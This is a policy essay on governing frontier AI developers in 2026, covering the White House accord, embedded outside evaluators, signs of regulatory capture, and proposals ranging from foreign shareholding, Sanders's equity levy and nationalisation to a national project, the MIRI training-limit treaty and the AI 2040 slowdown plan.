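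Officials need the companies' help. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable* that governments often don't know what questions to ask about AI, and that rules written without the industry's expertise could do harm. In the same article, Jeff Hauser, who campaigns against corporate influence in government, accepted that officials should collect as much information from companies as they can, but objected to letting companies write the rules. The two positions are compatible, and the chemical weapons negotiators came close to satisfying both when they tested draft inspection rules in working plants.

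Clayton prefers a comparison with finance, pointing out that the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to chair, developed models of risk together with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The SEC's history partly weakens this comparison. In 2004 it let the largest investment banks volunteer for supervision and use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. It ended the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and its then chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that voluntary regulation does not work. Where cooperation with banks has worked better, the regulator could usually order a bank to change course if talks failed.

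### Evaluators with badges

Outside evaluators are the main check already operating on the developers. In September Amodei offered them "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon committed his company to something similar.

Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff have access much like an employee's, and the company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed in advance and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential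 information and ask for delays.

The scope of evaluators' access could matter more than their right to publish. An evaluator who is free to explore may find a problem that nobody thought to put in the contract, while one with a narrow assignment will mostly find the kinds of problems both sides expected. If a company can remove confidential material from a report, readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph held a trade secret or something embarrassing. It would help if evaluators could always say when they disagreed with a cut, and if some official received the full text.

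A company could also admit several evaluators, including one with no ties to its investors or staff, which would partly address Sacks's complaint about METR.

Government examiners who work inside large banks are in a stronger position than the evaluators inside Anthropic, who are there by invitation and can't order the company to do anything. The law requires banks to admit the examiners, and the examiners' agency can order a bank to change.

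Some members of Congress doubt that access is enough. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu welcomed Amodei's offer but asked whether Anthropic could certify that it would always be able to turn its models off. The evaluators' task is also becoming more difficult. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, of an institute that supports mandatory audits, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

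### How to tell capture from oversight

Letting a company choose its own auditor is a warning sign if the company can also replace one who finds too much. Accountants who audit public companies face a similar problem, but a regulator can fine them or bar them from the work. AI auditors under the accord have no such regulator. The FRONTIER Act would provide one, along with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government study of whether the auditors were independent and whether there were enough of them.

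The minimum standards due in January would also look like capture if they only described what the signatories were already doing. Standards that required at least one signatory to make an expensive change to its practices would be more reassuring, especially if the companies published them and let outsiders object. The clearest sign of oversight would be if someone outside a company found a profitable model unsafe and used their power to block its release. A company's decision to hold back its own model is welcome, but the company can reverse it when a competitor catches up.

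The government's handling of incident reports is another test. If it treats Anthropic's late report more harshly than a similar one from a company that supplies the Pentagon, the reporting system will have become a way to reward companies it favors. Outsiders could make that comparison only if Michael published at least the dates and the penalties.

By most of these measures, the accord in December 2026 looked closer to capture than to oversight. Its weakness may reflect Trump's own views as much as Zuckerberg's drafting, since Trump had rejected broader regulation before the lunch. The new Congress could change the accord, but only with difficulty. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House, where Democrats will hold at least 250 seats, and 67 in the Senate, where they will hold at least 56. He sees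 some signs that majorities large enough to override a veto might support a law requiring developers to report incidents to Congress, so that Michael would no longer be the only one to hear about them.

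## What current proposals offer the companies, their staff and the military

Neither the White House accord nor Amodei's proposed law would change who owns the AI developers. Other proposals would spread the companies' shares around the world, give half of the shares to the public, nationalise the companies, merge them into one national project, or stop them from building more powerful models. Most of these plans are clearer about what owners would get or lose than about what staff or armed forces would.

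### Bostrom's company with foreign shareholders

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more corporations working under government rules, with shares that people and governments worldwide could buy. He thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this, so he is partly arguing against nationalisation.

Existing owners would keep their property and gain more potential buyers for it. Bostrom suggests several classes of share with equal claims on profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, which could let founders keep much of their control. If a company issued a billion shares with one vote each and a million shares with 1,000 votes each, the owners of the million shares would have half the votes and about 0.1% of the profits. Bostrom would like the votes to be spread widely too, but he allows for founders to hold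 the shares with the most votes. Staff would notice little change, apart from government vetting to catch spies.

Armed forces would remain customers. Bostrom compares AI developers with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which the American government controls closely without owning. The government is these contractors' main buyer, issues their security clearances, puts inspectors in their factories, and can require them to fill its orders first under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon has much less buying power over AI developers, and its agreement with Anthropic was worth very little compared with the company's value.

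The companies would have little reason to refuse this arrangement, but their investors would need to believe that the government would not seize a developer once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom thinks AI developers are more exposed to seizure than defence contractors, because they employ few people for their size and the public may blame them for lost jobs. He suggests that a developer keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending a signal. He also expects politicians and wealthy people who own shares to oppose confiscation.

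These are attempts to solve Fearon's commitment problem, but the American armed forces would have good reason to object to some of them. Commanders would not want foreign governments to be able to switch off computers their forces depend on, and a spy could steal any copy of the weights kept abroad. A government that expected a company to move its weights overseas might also seize them sooner. Relying on influential shareholders carries less of this risk, though they would have little reason to resist a takeover if they were paid in full.

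### Government stakes, from 5% to 50%

The American government had already taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, citing the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress had not approved the programme. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Supporters in the industry had in mind stakes of between 1% and 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

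CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed a government stake in the company with Trump and two cabinet secretaries. In July the talks were still at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and OpenAI wanted other developers to hand over similar stakes. OpenAI said it wanted to give the public a share of the gains from AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that the company also wanted close ties to the government to help protect it from regulation just before it sold shares to the public.

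If OpenAI gave the stake away, its owners would lose about a twentieth of their holdings. Executives and staff would keep their jobs. The public might get a worse deal than it seems, because a government that owned shares would have a financial reason to let the company release a questionable model and to rescue it if it failed.

The Pentagon has not asked for a stake in the big AI companies. Asked in September whether the government should own part of them, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said "I hope not", BOL News reported. He preferred to enforce existing laws when products fail. He had already seen that a customer can put heavy pressure on a supplier without owning any of it.

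Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a much larger stake. In June he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax any company earning more than $200 million a year from AI models, AI data centres, their chips or advanced robotics. The company would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the definition is wide enough to include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

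A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The President would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Commissioners could not have worked for any of the taxed companies in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years after leaving. One seat would go to someone representing public safety or national security, but the bill does not require that person to come from the military.

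The commission would appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. These directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Half the votes is enough to block a resolution, and usually enough to pass one, because small shareholders often don't vote. Executives would therefore keep their jobs only as long as the commission tolerated them.

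Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could begin by paying every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It is hard to see where the roughly $350 billion a year for these payments would come from. The bill is written so that the fund need not sell shares to make them, but its other income would be mostly dividends, and a company such as Anthropic, which spent more on computing in 2025 than it earned, has no profits to distribute.

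Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

### What the levy would cost an owner or an engineer

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares has to create 100 new ones to pay the levy, making 200 in all, because it can't hand over 50 of its existing shares. The table applies this to an invented company with 100 million shares worth $1,000 each, and compares the levy with two ways of buying the same 50% stake at the market price.

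| | Existing owners' shares | Price per share | Value of their shares | Cash they receive | Cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million of 100 million | $1,000 | $100 billion | None | None |
| Levy of 50% | 100 million of 200 million | $500 | $50 billion | None | None |
| Government buys half the existing shares | 50 million of 100 million | $1,000 | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
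| Government buys new shares from the company | 100 million of 200 million | $1,000 | $100 billion | None | $100 billion |

In the last row, the company itself receives the $100 billion, which doubles its value. The table assumes investors expect the company to do equally well under its new part-owner. If they expected the commission to hold back profitable models, the price would fall further in every case except the first.

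The levy costs the owners half their wealth, and neither purchase costs them anything. A gift of 5% would leave them with $95 billion.

An engineer with 1,000 shares would see their value fall from $1 million to $500,000. One with options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, could lose everything. An option to buy at $600 would be worth $400 the day before the levy and nothing the day after, unless the company changed the terms. Under Sanders's bill, the company would also have to give the Treasury one new share for each one it gave its staff, so paying an engineer $1 in shares would cost it $2. It would probably switch to paying cash. A new authority would want to keep the engineers, but those who disliked being paid in cash could join a start-up still too small for the tax.

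Buying half of these companies instead would cost about $7 trillion at Sanders's valuation, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. The stakes it has bought so far are much smaller. In August 2025 it bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was later worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. Intel gave up the shares largely in return for grants the government had already promised it.

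### Compensation and confiscation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation", which courts usually set at the market price. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that calling the levy a tax makes no difference. The levy would take half a company. The Supreme Court once found a taking over much less, when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable television box.

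LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* replies that governments may collect taxes in goods as well as money. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The case supports Sanders on the form of payment, but the shells gave Maryland no say in how anyone ran an oyster business. Courts would probably accept a small tax in nonvoting shares more readily than one that gave the government half the votes.

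A government can also avoid the question by getting companies to agree to hand over shares. The Volokh Conspiracy mentions subsidies and regulatory pressure, and says the Trump administration used such tools to acquire its stake in Intel. An owner who has agreed has a much weaker claim for compensation, even if refusing would have been very expensive.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, rejects any compensation for the owners of AI companies. When some readers took his column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) as a call for a bailout, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners "should get nothing", and the subtitle offers them "$20 and bus fare". He sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men, and argues that the public must take it from them as a matter of sovereignty.

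Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to do it. The Act doesn't let the President take over a company without payment. It once let him requisition property if the government paid for it, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could authorise the seizure of AI companies, but the government would still have to pay for them.

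Ackerman also complains that AI companies are becoming part of the security state. Confiscating them would not obviously help, because their new owner would be the government that commands the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

### A takeover after a crash

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the US government should turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies, but only if investors give up on them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the two developers may never make a steady profit, because models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, and because Chinese and open-source rivals give similar ones away.

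Waiting until a company is close to bankruptcy would solve most of the constitutional problem, because the company would be worth little and the government would owe its owners little. In bankruptcy, lenders get their money before shareholders do. Owners might then prefer a public takeover to closure, since they would have nothing left to protect.

Schneier and Sanders would run the research side like a national laboratory and the computing side like a public water or electricity company. Executives and investors would get no "golden parachute", meaning a large payment for leaving. Researchers would get civil-service pay, and those who wanted higher pay could look elsewhere. The plan offers staff the chance to work on the mission both companies were founded to pursue, without having to please investors.

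Most federal pay scales stop near $200,000, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. After a crash, researchers would have fewer rival offers, though probably still some from Google or Meta, which have other businesses to fund their research. Contractors run almost all the national laboratories, as the University of California ran Los Alamos, and can pay scientists more than the civil service does, so the laboratories are a poor precedent for this part of the plan. A public AI laboratory could also use a contractor, but taxpayers would then fund the salaries that Schneier and Sanders object to.

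The government would also have to keep paying Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies for the hardware the AI companies rent, or else buy or build its own data centres.

Schneier and Sanders don't discuss military use, but under their plan the armed forces would be dealing with another part of the same government. The President could quickly settle a dispute like the one over Claude, most likely in the Pentagon's favour unless Congress had set limits by law.

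R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both full nationalisation and partial government stakes because either would lead officials to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. It favours broad taxes and general rules instead. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute shares Kalash's worry about a government regulating companies it partly owns.

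The Volokh Conspiracy warns Sanders's supporters to imagine the powers he proposes in the hands of a President they dislike. If the administration had controlled half of Anthropic's votes in February 2026, it could have tried to elect directors who would drop the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, instead of calling the company a supply-chain risk. The independent commission Sanders proposes is meant to prevent this, but the Supreme Court has been weakening the rules that protect members of such commissions from dismissal.

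The argument that government ownership would slow innovation is less persuasive in this debate because many supporters of ownership want AI development to slow down.

### One national project

In a national project, the government would direct the most advanced AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should start one, but asks how it could do so more safely. The President might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to reserve so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would legally remain private. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts disagree about whether this approach would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

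Owners would keep their shares, whose value would depend on the government's contracts. Executives would lose most of their authority. Congress would empower a board of technical experts to decide whether to train each new model and how much freedom to give the AI systems that help with research.

Technical staff would gain more than under the other proposals. They could trigger an emergency pause themselves. Anyone with a safety concern could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and the process would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. The government would give up little by granting these rights, and researchers would gain influence over safety, which some of them want more than money.

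The project would also have a division to follow rival countries' progress and plan for emergencies, such as a military threat, the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The Pentagon would presumably be one of the project's main customers and would no longer have to negotiate with a private supplier, but the board could withhold a model that it wanted.

It is much less clear how the government would bring several rival developers into one project, and Barnett and Scher also left this question open. A merger is attractive because the five leading developers together had about three and a half times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as OpenAI alone. But five chief executives would be competing for one job. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders, and some of them could end up working for those leaders again.

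The amount the losing companies' owners received would depend on how the companies were merged. In one version of Bostrom's model, a single favoured company buys its rivals while the government agrees not to enforce competition law. The rivals' owners would be paid for their shares, though not much if they knew their companies had no future alone. The government could instead license only one company to train frontier models. The other companies' owners might then get very little, because American courts seldom order compensation when a new rule merely makes a business less valuable.

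*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes a third method, in which the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the weaker companies' most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to the leading company. A company would be paid for chips it owned, but Anthropic would have little to sell because it rents most of its computing power.

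A company that expected to lose out would have a strong reason to act first by suing, moving its best people abroad or publishing its model weights. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would at least let the losing companies buy shares in the winner's project. Hiring several developers as contractors, as the army did with companies in the Manhattan Project, would leave fewer losers, but the developers would have to share the methods they compete on.

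### A ban on larger models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, believes that nobody can yet build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without risking human extinction. In November 2025 four of its researchers, including Barnett and Scher, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor somewhat smaller ones. By comparison, Sanders's bill applies only to models trained with at least ten times that much computation, and MacAskill's project would let outsiders use a thousand times as much before they needed permission.

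Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a registered site that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to enforce. Officials would track people with the relevant skills and interview some of them.

Owners would lose more under this plan than under any other except outright confiscation. They could keep selling services based on existing models that the coalition considered safe, but investors value these companies mainly for their future models. The government would probably owe the owners nothing, since courts have usually allowed it to ban dangerous activities without paying compensation. Executives would run a business that could no longer improve its main product by the usual means.

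Many AI researchers would have to change fields. A government could pay them to work on safety or on medical uses of AI, much as Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists. The AI researchers would be more expensive to satisfy, because they would be giving up some of the best-paid jobs in the world, whereas the Soviet scientists' salaries had collapsed.

The limits would bind governments as well as companies. An army could keep using existing models, but it could not train a larger one in secret without breaking the treaty. The Pentagon might accept this if it were confident that China's forces were obeying the same limit, but would almost certainly refuse otherwise.

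No company would accept such a treaty's limits alone, but a ban on everyone is easier to accept because a developer that stops doesn't lose customers to competitors that continue. Some executives have already asked for a slowdown that applies to every developer, though Amodei, the most prominent of them, opposes a full pause.

### A slower race to 2040

*AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let the companies continue. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast.

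The two governments would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, while companies in several countries kept developing AI carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, wants developers to reveal "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

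The companies' owners would do far better than under the MIRI treaty. The economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, according to the podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Staff would keep their jobs for some time, but by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would be in paid work, so many staff would presumably lose their jobs to the systems they had built.

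Executives would give up secrecy as well as speed. Companies that were behind would gain from reading the leader's methods, and the leader would have the most to lose. Its weights would still be secret, but a rival with enough chips and full knowledge of those methods could train a similar model. The leading company would therefore be the hardest to persuade, and the two governments would probably have to compel it.

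This much openness would be even harder for armed forces. An army that revealed how it had trained a model to find targets would show its enemies how to deceive the model. Military models would need either an exemption, which a government could use to hide a fast project, or security-cleared inspectors whom both countries trusted.

Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have already attacked the plan because they don't accept that superintelligence would threaten humanity. Kokotajlo told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even though its audience probably wouldn't listen.

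### Chinese developers and China's armed forces

Sanders's levy and the American takeover plans would do nothing to restrain Chinese developers. The plans might even help a Chinese company that gives away models a few months behind the best, because it would attract more customers if American companies slowed down. Sanders's proposal includes rules to stop American companies from escaping the tax by moving abroad, but these would not stop researchers from taking jobs in China. The rules apply if the same shareholders still own most of the company, or if its managers and much of its business stay in the United States.

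Bostrom would let China's government and citizens buy shares in American developers, perhaps up to 20% of a company. If those were all one-vote shares in the hypothetical company with two share classes, China would have about 10% of the votes. Bostrom hopes that a share of the profits would make China less desperate to win the AI race. He accepts that the United States might still refuse to sell China the most powerful systems, and that China would probably keep building its own. Dividends would not reassure Chinese generals who feared an attack by American forces with better AI.

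An American national project would start by treating China as a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants it to develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement, including controls built into the chips, in case the two governments later decide to stop racing.

Only the MIRI treaty and the AI Futures plan would put Chinese and American developers under the same rules. The treaty would make DeepSeek and Alibaba stop training larger models, while the plan would let them continue slowly. They might resent being held behind American companies, which would keep the better models they already had. China's government could overrule them, but it might object to its armed forces being held behind in the same way.

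Military sites would be harder to check. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty can ignore groups that small. A thousand of them, hidden on an army base, could reach it in a month. Inspectors would therefore need to account for nearly every advanced chip from the factory onwards, and both countries would have to let foreign inspectors search military sites for missing ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members a similar right to demand inspections, and none of them used it in the first 25 years.

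The MIRI draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage a dangerous project in a country that refused to stop it. Sabotaging a Chinese or American army base could start a war between two countries with nuclear weapons.
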